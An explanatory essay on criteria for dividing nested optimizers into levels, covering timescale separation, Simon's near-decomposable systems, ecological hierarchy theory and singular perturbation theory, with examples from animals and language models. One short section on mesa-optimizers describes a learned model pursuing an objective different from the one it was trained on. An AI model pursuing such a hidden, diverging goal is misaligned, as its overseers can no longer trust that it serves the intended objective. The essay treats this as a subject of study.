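# Timescale separation and levels of selection as criteria for dividing nested optimizers

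## Nested optimizers and the problem of dividing them

Nested optimizers are two or more processes of improvement, one of which shapes or selects the other. The oldest example is natural selection acting on animals that learn. A recent one is the training of a language model, a program that predicts and produces text. Training improves the model, and the finished model can then get better at a new task during a single conversation. People who study such systems often divide them into "levels" without saying what justifies the division. It is also unclear what any such division implies about which of the levels, if any, pursues a goal.

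Optimization here means any process that moves a system towards better scores on some measure. An engineer may specify the measure in advance, or a biologist may work it out afterwards, as with the number of surviving offspring. The process often improves a policy, which is a rule that links situations to actions. An insect can follow the policy "search near blue surfaces first" without being able to state it. A learning algorithm changes a policy based on experience. When one optimization process is nested inside another, the outer loop shapes the inner loop by evaluating its results.

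Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is training in which an outer loop improves the way an inner loop learns. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, write it as a search for the best settings $\Phi$ of the inner procedure. In simplified notation:

$$\Phi_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \operatorname{mean}_{T}\ \ell_T(\theta, \Phi)$$

Each $T$ is a task from some range of tasks, and the mean is over that range. $\theta$ is whatever the inner procedure adjusts while it works on a task, and $\ell_T$ is the loss on task $T$, which rises as performance gets worse. The outer loop looks for the $\Phi$ with the lowest average loss. The formula has two levels because $\Phi$ and $\theta$ have different roles. It doesn't include time, so it would be the same if the outer loop ran nearly as fast as the inner one.

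### An animal that learns

In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) describes learning in nature as happening at three nested scales, which for animals in general are genetic evolution, lifetime learning and moment-to-moment behaviour. Evolution builds in general structure, such as a grasp of how objects move. Over a lifetime, an individual learns how families of tasks work, for instance how to get around a city. Within a single task, it adapts on the spot, as people do when they look for a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each slower process makes the next faster one more efficient.

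One of the first experiments on learning to learn showed the lower two optimizers at work. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which earned a reward regardless of its position, and introduced a new pair every six trials. The best policy is to guess on the first trial and use the outcome to choose on the other five. Over a great many pairs, the monkeys slowly learned this policy, which then let them quickly learn which object was rewarded in each new pair.

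Even in ordinary cases, the line between what evolution contributes and what learning contributes is blurry. Rats have place cells, brain cells that fire when the animal is in one particular spot. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) points out that the tendency to form them is innate, since a map of space appears the first time pups explore outside the nest. But experience determines which cell fires in which spot, and does so again in every new environment.

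Evolution can shape learning even though animals do not inherit what their parents learned. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a model that shows how, and *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* gives a simplified version. Each genotype is a string of 20 bits. One target string succeeds and all others score equally badly, however close they are, so a random string has about one chance in a million of success. The model then adds learning: each individual flips bits at random for several rounds during its life, and any that hits the target has extra offspring. The offspring inherit the original string, not the altered one. Because a string that starts closer to the target is more likely to reach it, selection acting on the results of learning favors strings near the target, whereas without learning it would favor only the target itself.

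### A language model in training and in use

A language model is a neural network, which means that its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats one small step, gradient descent, an enormous number of times:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \nabla_{W_t} \mathcal{L}(W_t; x_t)$$

$W_t$ is the set of weights at step $t$, $x_t$ is a piece of training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_{W_t} \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by a distance that depends on the learning rate $\eta_t$.

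The fastest process starts when training ends. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested what it could learn from its context, the text it processes at one time. They typically gave it between 10 and 100 worked examples, followed by a new case. On one simple task, removing random symbols from a word, the model did better with more examples, though its weights did not change. They called this in-context learning and described it as the inner loop of a meta-learning process, with training as the outer loop. *When Context Sticks* (2026) makes the same division. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) widens the inner loop to include every kind of adaptation within a context, not only learning from worked examples.

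"Learning" may not be the right word. Brown and colleagues leave open, in a footnote, whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from training. Zador writes that in neuroscience, learning means a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, so an adaptation that disappears when the conversation ends would hardly qualify. Behrouz and colleagues compare deployed models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but form no lasting new ones. As with the bit strings, nothing from the inner loop gets back into the weights unless developers later train on the transcript.

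The choice of training recipe, which covers the data, the learning rate and what to reward, is a level above the weight updates. Developers may choose the recipe by hand or set up another search to do it. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that used such a search, a 2018 DeepMind system (not a language model) that played capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents learned from points it earned during matches. A second process judged agents by their wins and replaced weak agents with mutated copies of strong ones. The mutations changed the agents' internal rewards and learning settings. The designers cared about wins, but wins carry very little information per match. Points are plentiful but can mislead, since an agent can accumulate them while its team loses.

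Side by side, the two cases look like this:

| | Animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Genetic evolution changes which genes are common | Developers, or an automated search, change the training recipe |
| Middle | Lifetime learning changes connections in the brain | Gradient descent changes the weights |
| Fastest | Behaviour changes from moment to moment | The model adapts to the text in its context |

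The rows give an order and little more. Many writers match the training of weights with evolution instead of lifetime learning. The number of rows is also a matter of choice, as simulations that combine evolution with learning show. *What if eye...?* has two loops, an outer one that evolves eye designs and an inner one in which each simulated animal learns a visual task. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* also has two, but its outer loop represents evolution, development and earlier learning together.

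*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) uses three nested loops. Each generation had 1,000 slightly different networks, and each network lived for 400 trials of one task. In each trial, the network received two signals in succession, responded, and then received feedback. Within a trial, neural activity held the signals. Between trials, feedback altered the network's connections. Across generations, an evolutionary procedure adjusted the networks' initial connections and how readily each could change. After 1,000 generations, the evolved networks could learn a same-or-different task that Miconi had excluded from their evolution. "Inner" and "outer" are relative terms, since the middle loop here is what an ordinary meta-learning experiment calls the outer loop.

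### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Writers on AI safety mostly use two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The base optimizer is the outer process, usually gradient descent, that searches for a model that scores well. A mesa-optimizer is a model that this search finds and that itself runs a search, using its own criterion.

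"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that the objective a learned optimizer pursues can differ from the one used to select it. For example, an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red may seek red things instead when the doors are blue. The paper illustrates the two optimizers with evolution and the human brain, a comparison described in a footnote as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

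*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities and ranks them against an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, even though it keeps water in a bottle, and neither are most plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Evolution itself is a doubtful case because nothing in it explicitly represents fitness, so "process of improvement" is the safer phrase. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) is looser, and uses "base" for the learning that changes weights and "mesa-optimization" for the learning that happens in context. It adds that the inner algorithm may have a quite different learning rate or updating procedure from the outer one. Under the strict definition, determining whether in-context learning is mesa-optimization requires finding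 out what the network computes internally.

### Two questions

Discussions of nested optimizers tend to conflate two questions. The first is what makes two levels distinct, such as why evolution and learning count as two processes rather than one complicated process. The second is what makes a level agentic. A selecting level retains or changes variants according to their results, whether or not it pursues a goal. At an agentic level, some system steers outcomes towards a goal and would act differently if its actions had different effects.

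An experiment on wasps helps to distinguish nested optimizers. Female *Nasonia vitripennis* lay their eggs on the pupae of other insects, and they can learn to associate a colour with these hosts. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) describes how experimenters bred for this ability. Each female laid eggs on hosts against a yellow or a blue background. A day later, the experimenters put her in a transparent tube with one yellow end and one blue end. In four selected lines, only females that chose the colour of their training founded the next generation; in four control lines, the experimenters picked the founders at random. Within ten generations, the selected lines had become better at forming associations, while the control lines showed no consistent change.

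In the laboratory, the inner loop is a wasp learning a colour, and the outer loop is selection on how well she learns it. The outer loop plainly involves agents, because the experimenters wanted better learners and would presumably have changed the procedure if it had bred worse ones. The same wasps could instead live in a meadow where the colour of the surfaces on which hosts are found varies from place to place. Females that learn the local colour would find more hosts and leave more daughters. The inner loop would be unchanged, and the outer loop would still retain variants according to their results, perhaps over the same number of generations and through the same genes, but nobody would be choosing them. Whatever made evolution and learning two levels in the laboratory would also make them two levels in the meadow, without an agent in the outer loop.

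A critic could reply that the experimenters, who controlled selection, were a third level above it. That may be right, but the critic would still have to identify the agent by some means other than counting loops.

The wasp's own learning is no easier to classify. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that one kind of causation accounts for natural selection, the shaping of individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures. If he was right, lifetime learning is a selecting level, and we need a further test to show that the wasp pursues a goal.

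### Four answers to the first question

One way to divide nested optimizers is by timescale, treating two levels as distinct when the fast process can settle before the slow one has changed much. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this criterion when it describes a slow outer measure, such as death or bankruptcy, that trains and constrains a fast inner one.

Another answer is that a level exists wherever there are units of selection, which are entities that vary, pass on their variation, and differ in survival or reproduction because of it. Business firms vary and go bankrupt but, as the same essay argues, cannot copy themselves, so they would make a poor level.

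On a third view, the levels depend on the observer, who decides which variables to track and how large a change must be to count. An observer who chose differently would divide the same system somewhere else, or not at all.

The remaining answer is that learning systems form a continuum without sharp levels. Behrouz and colleagues order the parts of a model by how often each updates, and treat a fast-changing context and frozen weights as the extremes of a spectrum.

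## The view that gaps between rates of change mark levels

The case for dividing systems by timescale began in economics. People who study a single industry usually ignore its weak links to the rest of the economy. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) justified this mathematically by showing that, roughly, weak links take a long time to have much effect. Simon turned this result into a general account of how complex systems divide into levels, which ecologists, philosophers and theorists of evolution later took up.

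A timescale is the typical time a variable takes to change appreciably, or to settle after a disturbance. On this view, two processes belong to different levels when one has a much longer timescale than the other. The parameter ε is the fast timescale divided by the slow one, and the closer it is to zero, the clearer the separation between levels. A wasp's learning takes a day at most, while selection for better learners takes generations, so this view puts them on different levels.

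### Near-decomposable systems

The parts of a near-decomposable system interact strongly within groups and weakly between groups. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after several hours the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, though some rooms may still be much warmer than others. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

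The behaviour comes from the sizes of the heat-flow coefficients. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. In a numerical example with eight cubicles in three rooms, Simon set the coefficients between adjoining cubicles at 100 within a room and at 1 or 2 across the wall of a room. He drew two general conclusions about systems of this kind:

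- In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. A room approaches the average of its own cubicles' starting temperatures, with little help from next door.
- In the long run, each group depends on the others only in an aggregate way. The heat that reaches the next room depends on how warm this room is on average, and hardly at all on which of its cubicles was hot to begin with.

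After the first few hours, then, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

Ando and Simon had already proved the general result for linear systems, in which each variable changes in proportion to a weighted sum of the variables. As the links between groups approach zero, such a system behaves in the short run like a set of independent groups and in the long run like a system with a single variable for each group. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices. These results do not amount to a theorem about animals or neural networks, which are nonlinear in many other ways.

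### A chain with two levels

A Markov chain makes the theorem easy to check by hand. It is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Take four states in two pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. At each step, the chain switches to the other member of its pair with probability 0.4, and crosses to the corresponding state of the other pair with probability 0.001. Otherwise it stays put. In the order A1, A2, B1, B2, the transition matrix is:

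$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.599&0.4&0.001&0\\0.4&0.599&0&0.001\\0.001&0&0.599&0.4\\0&0.001&0.4&0.599\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current one. The eigenvalues of the matrix are 1, 0.998, 0.2 and 0.198. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the equilibrium, in which all four states are equally likely. Each of the others is the fraction of an imbalance that remains after one step. An imbalance between the pairs has eigenvalue 0.998, so it shrinks by only 0.2% per step. Imbalances within the pairs have eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.198, so they shrink by about 80% per step.

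To turn an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a settling time, take $-1/\ln\lambda$, the number of steps in which the imbalance falls to about 37% of its starting size. This gives about 500 steps between pairs and about 0.6 steps within them, so ε is roughly 0.0012. If the chain starts in A1, the probabilities develop like this:

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 and B2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.400 | 0.001 |
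| 5 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.316 |
| 2,000 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.491 |

By step 5, the chain has all but forgotten which member of pair A it started in, but it has a 99.5% chance of still being in pair A. From then on, a single number describes it well: the probability $q$ of being in pair A, which follows the rule

$$q_{t+1}=0.999\,q_t+0.001\,(1-q_t)$$

This corresponds to having one thermometer per room in the heat example. In this chain the rule is exact from the first step, because the chain is as likely to cross to the other pair from A1 as from A2. Suppose instead that every crossing went between A1 and B1, with probability 0.002, and that A2 and B2 had no link to the other pair. The starting state would matter for the first step or two. After that, the chain would spend about half its time in each member of a pair, so it would cross to the other pair at an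 average rate of about 0.001 per step. The details inside a pair would then affect the other pair only through that average.

Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, states the general pattern for matrices of probabilities like this one. As the matrix is repeatedly multiplied by itself, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical fairly soon, so the starting state within a group no longer matters. Much later, the blocks in each column also come to match, so the starting group no longer matters either.

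The gap depends entirely on how weak the links between pairs are. If $a$ is the probability of switching within a pair and $b$ is the probability of crossing between pairs, the eigenvalues are 1, $1-2b$, $1-2a$ and $1-2a-2b$. With $a$ still at 0.4, raising $b$ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the slow settling time from about 500 steps to about 50. Raising it to 0.1 cuts the time to about 4.5 steps, only about seven times the fast one, and the gap nearly closes. At that value, the probabilities of A1 and A2 differ by only two percentage points after two steps, but 18% of the total has already crossed to pair B, so pair A never settles internally before a substantial share of the probability has left it. The formula has no threshold value of $b$ at which two levels become one.

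These examples are limited as guides to nested optimizers for two reasons. First, neither the building nor the chain is improving at anything. They have levels in the timescale sense but no inner or outer loop, so we can at most use a gap to find where one process ends and another begins, once we know that both are processes of improvement. Second, their slow variables are averages or totals of their fast ones. The temperature of a room is an average over its cubicles, but a wasp's genes are not an average of her choices, and a language model's weights are not an average of the text in its context. Describing nested optimizers usually requires a related branch of mathematics, in which fast variables settle onto a "slow manifold" set by separate slow variables.

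### Why nature might have such gaps

Simon admitted that near-decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all imaginable systems. But he thought they were common in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally were rare.

Chemistry was one of Simon's main examples. A typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. A hydrogen bond, which often links one molecule to another, has about 10, so anyone who ignores bonds weaker than covalent ones will see separate molecules. Small, tightly bound systems also vibrate faster than the larger, more loosely bound systems they make up. Simon gave their wave numbers, which are proportional to frequency, as 10² to 10³ per centimetre for the vibrations of molecules, 10⁴ to 10⁵ for the electrons of atoms, and 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ for the rotation of nuclei.

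The gaps in this list are very uneven. The nearest values for molecules and electrons differ by a factor of ten, while the nearest values for electrons and nuclei differ by a factor of ten thousand. There is no gap between the rotations of molecules, at 1 to 10² per centimetre, and their vibrations. This gives the timescale view some support, since rotation and vibration are both things that a molecule does, and few people would put them on separate levels.

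Simon had much less evidence for social systems. He thought it "probably true" that larger units change more slowly there too, and cited the general belief that higher-ranking executives plan further ahead.

Simon also argued that evolution should produce hierarchies, because complex things mostly have time to evolve only if they are built from stable intermediate pieces. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work whenever a customer telephones. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart at every interruption. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so he loses only the piece he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation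 of the expected number of part-additions gives a figure nearer 2,000, which hardly weakens the argument.

The story explains why nature contains parts within parts, but a gap in rates also requires the links within the pieces to be stronger than the links between them. Simon supported this with examples rather than a proof. He also didn't rule out that the hierarchy we see depends partly on the observer. If some important systems were complex without being hierarchical, he wrote, they might largely escape our notice, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we are capable of.

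Simon (1977) later brought the idea closer to a working method in *The Organization of Complex Systems*, first published in 1973. He imagined watching a system for a total time $T$ with instruments that miss any change shorter than $\tau$. Motions with frequencies far below $1/T$ are too slow to notice, so the observer can treat them as constants. Motions with frequencies above $1/\tau$ are so fast that the parts involved always seem to be in equilibrium. The motions with frequencies between these two ranges make up the level under study.

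Someone who watches a wasp for a day, testing her choices every few minutes, can separate the processes behind her behavior by their speed. Her genes don't change, so the observer can treat them as fixed. Her nerve cells fire too quickly to follow, so the observer sees only their overall effect. The observer can follow her learning, which slowly shifts her preference between yellow and blue. If learning were nearly as fast as nerve firing, or evolution nearly as fast as learning, the observer would have to model two or three of these processes together.

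### Rates instead of parts, types or sizes

Biology textbooks usually rank levels by what is made of what, from molecules through cells and organs to organisms and populations. The philosophical case for using rates of change instead rests largely on problems with this criterion and two others.

Composition relates a part only to its own whole. Heart cells are a level below the heart and liver cells are a level below the liver, but it does not follow that heart cells and liver cells are on the same level, since neither is part of the other. Philosophers who define levels by the working parts of a mechanism have offered a necessary condition for two things to share a level, but generalizing about "the cellular level" also requires a sufficient condition. Speaking only of particular cases, such as this heart and these cells, avoids the inconsistency, but the levels then explain much less because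 nothing learned about one hierarchy carries over to the next.

Dividing nested optimizers by composition has a more basic difficulty, which is that the inner loop often isn't part of the outer one in any ordinary sense. For example, the text in a language model's context is not a component of its weights. In Miconi's simulations, the same network carried both inner loops, so composition can't separate them, but their rates clearly differ.

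A second criterion sorts things by organizational type, such as single cell, multicellular animal or colony. A solitary animal then ranks above a solitary bacterium. But the animal is not made of solitary bacteria, so the ranking compares different kinds of organism and does not identify the levels within any one of them. Partnerships between organisms of different types, such as the fungus and alga in a lichen, do not clearly fit the ranking.

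Spatial size looks like a more objective criterion, and it often works in physics and chemistry, where parts that interact strongly tend to be close together. In other fields, strong interaction depends less on closeness. Simon noticed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances, so he defined social groups by who interacts with whom rather than by who lives nearby. Size also varies widely within a single level, since organisms range from bacteria to whales.

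On this argument, rates are a better criterion than composition because they bear directly on how processes can affect one another. If two processes run at similar speeds, each can respond to the other's changes as they happen. If one is far slower, it is effectively constant for the faster one and responds only to the faster one's average behavior. We can therefore use rates, but not composition, to tell both when two processes are on the same level and when they are not.

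The criterion sorts processes, so a single object can take part in several levels at once. A nerve cell fires within milliseconds, strengthens its connections over hours and may survive for decades. The criterion also doesn't require anything to reproduce. Business firms could therefore occupy a level defined by how slowly they change, even though they make a poor level if levels need units of selection.

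The criterion's weak point is deciding what counts as one process. "Learning" in a wasp might mean the few minutes in which she associates a colour with a host, the much longer time in which the memory becomes stable, or both. Each choice gives a different rate, and philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing. So the criterion can look firmer than it is, since the rates can be measured only after somebody has decided what to measure. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, go further and doubt that nature has universal, discrete levels, preferring "quasi levels" found by studying causes at different scales.

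### Hierarchy theory in ecology

Ecologists were using rates in this way decades before the recent philosophical debate. Levels are awkward to define by composition in ecology, since an ecosystem includes soil, water and dead leaves as well as organisms. In *Hierarchy theory and ecosystem models*, Webster (1978) used how fast things behave to separate levels vertically, and how much they interact to separate systems horizontally within a level. He was willing to revise the textbook list of levels accordingly, treating ecosystems as made up of interacting organisms, and populations and communities as subunits of ecosystems rather than natural systems in their own right.

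In the 1980s, Allen and Starr's *Hierarchy* brought hierarchy theory into ecology from business administration, where Simon had worked. In 1986, Robert O'Neill and three co-authors, including Allen, argued in *A Hierarchical Concept of Ecosystems* that organization comes from differences in process rates, and that the theory offered an objective way to divide an ecosystem into its parts. In practice, an ecologist would measure how quickly each component responds to a change or recovers from one, group the components with similar speeds, and look for gaps between the groups.

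The reason a slow level can ignore a fast one is that slow components filter out fast signals. Take a component that relaxes towards its input with timescale $\tau$, and let the input rise and fall with angular frequency $\omega$. The component follows the input with its swings reduced by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\omega\tau)^2}}$$

More than 99% of the swing gets through when the input changes slowly, with $\omega\tau = 0.1$, but only about a tenth does when it changes quickly, with $\omega\tau = 10$. A tenfold difference in speed therefore removes most of the signal, but not all of it. A leaf adjusts within minutes when a cloud passes, while the trunk of the same tree grows according to roughly the season's average light.

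Ecologists have always used other criteria alongside rate. *Hierarchy Theory*, an online entry from the International Society for the Systems Sciences, lists five criteria that it credits to Allen. An upper level is the context of the lower one, constrains it, behaves more slowly, contains entities with greater integrity and stronger bonds, and consists of the lower level. According to the entry, these often go together, but sometimes only one or a few apply.

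The criterion about bonds is hard to reconcile with Simon's chemistry, where the strongest bonds are at the bottom. Containment and rank also don't always match. A general constrains her soldiers and probably plans on a longer timescale than they do, but she doesn't consist of them. The same is true of weights and context. If the criteria conflict in a particular case, somebody has to decide which one defines a level and which ones only tend to accompany it. Those who hold the timescale view choose rate. Their best reason is the filtering argument, which explains why a slow process would also provide context and constraint for a faster one, since anything that barely changes while the fast process runs is a fixed condition for it.

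### Evolution as multilevel learning

Simon and the ecologists started from systems that already had levels and asked how to describe them. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that nothing can learn or evolve without separated timescales. It treats evolution as learning in the mathematical sense, with a loss function in the role of fitness, and proposes seven principles for a universe in which this can happen.

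Three of the principles concern rates. "Hierarchy of scales" is the principle that evolving systems contain variables that change on different timescales. "Frequency gaps" is the principle that these variables fall into distinct levels, with sufficiently wide gaps between their frequencies, though it does not define how wide is sufficient. The third is "renormalizability", a term from physics for the case where the same large-scale equations, with different parameters, apply at different scales. Here it means that one can describe the fast variables statistically in terms of the slow ones, without tracking each fast variable.

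The argument for these principles starts from the premise that, to survive, a system has to predict at least roughly how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Partial knowledge is enough for this only if the fine detail mostly doesn't matter. For example, an animal decides whether to drink from a pool by colour and smell, without a theory of molecules. Vanchurin and colleagues argue that in a universe without gaps between scales, nothing could survive without first discovering the fundamental laws of physics, yet organisms evolved for billions of years before anyone did that.

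They call any system that predicts in this way an observer. The term covers every form of life and even inanimate things that react through feedback, and they say explicitly that it doesn't imply a mind. Their levels are therefore no reason to regard any particular level as agentic.

They hold that life needs at least three timescales. The fastest variables belong to the environment, the intermediate ones to the phenotype (an organism's body and behaviour), and the slowest to the genotype. Two scales would be enough for a simple kind of learning, in which a slow observer learns regularities from fast-changing surroundings. The case for a third is that organisms die, so what a lineage has learned has to be stored in something that changes more slowly than an organism and can be copied. In their account, the slowest variables become digital, as in DNA, and gain the ability to replicate. How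 well they replicate depends on the loss, and natural selection begins.

Slow levels absorb information from fast ones during learning and pass it back down when the system predicts. This fits nested optimizers better than the heated building does, because the slow variables store what the system has learned rather than an average of the fast ones.

Vanchurin and colleagues treat the environment as the fastest level, but they also say a system cannot survive where the properties of its environment change faster than it can learn them. These claims are compatible if the state of the environment changes quickly while its regularities change slowly. A wasp may meet a new surface every few seconds, but learning which colour goes with hosts helps only if that colour stays the same long enough for the wasp to use what it has learned.

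Much of this is assumed. Vanchurin and colleagues postulate that every evolving system minimizes some loss function, and acknowledge that this equates survival with solving an optimization problem. They also reached the principles by working backwards from the known features of biological evolution, so it is unsurprising that the principles lead back to those features. For instance, they present replication as a consequence of the seven principles, but the sixth principle already states that units can replicate on every level.

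Two of the theory's postulates assume a separation of timescales, but the theory is also meant to show that learning in a complex environment produces one, by splitting the adjustable variables into at least two classes, one faster and one slower. Of the theory's claims, this one matters most for nested optimizers, because it would mean that levels can form inside a single learning process without anyone building them in. The result depends on modelling the system as a neural network that minimizes a loss, and two classes of different speed need not have a wide gap between them. The three scales of life are less secure still, because the step from two to three relies on facts about organisms as well as on the mathematics of learning.

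If the argument from survival works, it shows only that a universe with observers must have gaps between rates of change somewhere. A biologist studying one species, or an engineer studying one training run, would still have to measure the rates to find out whether there is a gap there.

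## When fast variables follow slow ones

Singular perturbation theory is the second mathematical basis for dividing a system by timescale. Its main result is that if one variable moves much faster than another and reliably settles, we can replace the fast variable with a formula and keep an equation only for the slow one. Unlike the theorem about near-decomposable systems, the theory doesn't require the slow variables to be averages or totals of the fast ones.

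Berglund (2001), in *Perturbation Theory of Dynamical Systems*, writes the standard form as

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=g(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the fast variable and $y$ the slow one, and each can stand for several variables. Dividing the first equation by ε shows that when ε is small, $x$ changes quickly unless $f$ is close to zero.

The motion has two phases, with a simpler model for each. At first $y$ barely moves, so we can hold it constant and watch $x$ settle. Afterwards $x$ stays close to a value at which $f(x,y)=0$. Setting ε to zero and solving that equation gives a settled value $x^*(y)$ for each $y$, and putting it into the second equation gives the reduced model:

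$$\frac{dy}{dt}=g(x^*(y),\,y)$$

The perturbation is "singular" because setting ε to zero turns the differential equation for $x$ into an algebraic one, so we can no longer choose the initial value of $x$.

### An example with an exact solution

Take the system

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{x-y}{\varepsilon},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x$$

The fast variable $x$ moves towards $y$, while $y$ falls at a speed equal to $x$. In the limit of complete timescale separation, $x=y$, so the reduced model is $dy/dt=-y$ and $y$ decays at a rate of 1.

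To find the true rates, look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ both shrink in proportion to $e^{-rt}$. This requires $\varepsilon r^2-r+1=0$, so

$$r=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\varepsilon}}{2\varepsilon}$$

| ε | Slow rate | Fast rate | Fast rate divided by slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 98.99 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 8.87 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The reduced model is nearly right at ε = 0.01, but the true rate is 13% higher than predicted at ε = 0.1 and 38% higher at ε = 0.2. This is because $x$ lags behind the falling $y$, so $x$ is always a little too large and pulls $y$ down faster than predicted.

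At ε = 0.25 the two modes coincide. Above that value the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so $x$ and $y$ oscillate as they shrink. At ε = 0.5, both oscillate with a period of about 6.3 time units and shrink at a rate of 1, so the system has no separate fast and slow modes.

This threshold, which the four-state chain lacked, comes from the system's feedback loop, in which a high $y$ raises $x$ and a high $x$ then lowers $y$. If $y$ decayed independently of $x$, with $dy/dt=-y$, the rates would be 1 and $1/\varepsilon$, and the system would not oscillate at any value of $\varepsilon$. The threshold of 0.25 is therefore specific to this system, and other systems have different thresholds or none.

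### When the reduced model is valid

A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee that the reduced model is accurate. If we reverse one sign in the example, so that $dx/dt=+(x-y)/\varepsilon$, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero still gives $x=y$ and the same reduced model. But $x$ now moves rapidly away from $y$, so the model no longer describes the system.

Tikhonov's theorem gives the missing conditions. As *Tracking nonautonomous attractors in singularly perturbed systems of ODEs* (2024) explains, the fast subsystem must have a stable equilibrium $x^*(y)$ for each fixed $y$, with stability uniform over the relevant range of $y$. The fast variable must also start in that equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of points from which it would settle there. The slow variable then follows the reduced model ever more closely as ε shrinks, over any fixed period in which these conditions hold.

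The fast variable needs a short time to catch up. Let $d(t)$ be the distance at time $t$ between $x$ and the settled value for the current $y$. Berglund proves that, for some constants $A$, $B$ and $K$ that don't depend on ε,

$$d(t)\le A\varepsilon+B\,d(0)\,e^{-Kt/\varepsilon}$$

The first term is a lasting error of order ε, which arises because the target keeps moving. The second is the remaining effect of the starting position. With ε = 0.01 and $K=1$, less than 1% of that effect is left after 0.05 time units.

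The theorem guarantees less over long periods, because small errors in $y$ can grow. *Analytical Studies of Quasi Steady-State Model in Power System Long-Term Stability Analysis*, a 2013 paper, gives a version that holds for unlimited time, but it also requires the reduced model to settle at a stable equilibrium. A population whose environment keeps changing may never meet that condition.

Neil Fenichel's theorem of 1979 describes this geometrically. The points where $f(x,y)=0$ form a curve or surface called the critical manifold. The theorem applies to a bounded, closed piece of it that is "normally hyperbolic", meaning that small deviations in the fast variables shrink or grow at rates above some fixed positive minimum. For small enough ε, a true slow manifold then lies within a distance of order ε of that piece. Motion along the slow manifold approaches that of the reduced model as ε shrinks,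 as *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) explains. In the example, the critical manifold is the line $x=y$. The slow manifold at ε = 0.01 is the line $x=1.01y$, and a system that starts on this line stays on it.

Fenichel's theorem also covers manifolds that repel nearby states. *Characterizing Slow Exit and Entrance Points* (2012) notes that the slow manifold has the same stability type as the critical manifold, so a fast variable settles only if the critical manifold attracts nearby states. When it does, starting points fall into families whose members quickly converge on the same path, according to *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026). Starting points with different fast states can therefore have the same slow future.

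Generations and weight updates happen in discrete steps rather than continuously. *Discrete Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory* (2022) proves a slow-manifold theorem for systems that change this way.

### Reading the result as levels

On this account, the slow variable determines where the fast variable settles, and the fast variable affects the slow one only through that settled value. In the two-variable example, only $x$ changes $y$, but we can predict $y$ without tracking $x$ because $y$ determines where $x$ settles. *Delayed stability switches in singularly perturbed predator-prey models* (2016) describes the limit as "incorporating" fast processes into slow dynamics, which links models at different timescales.

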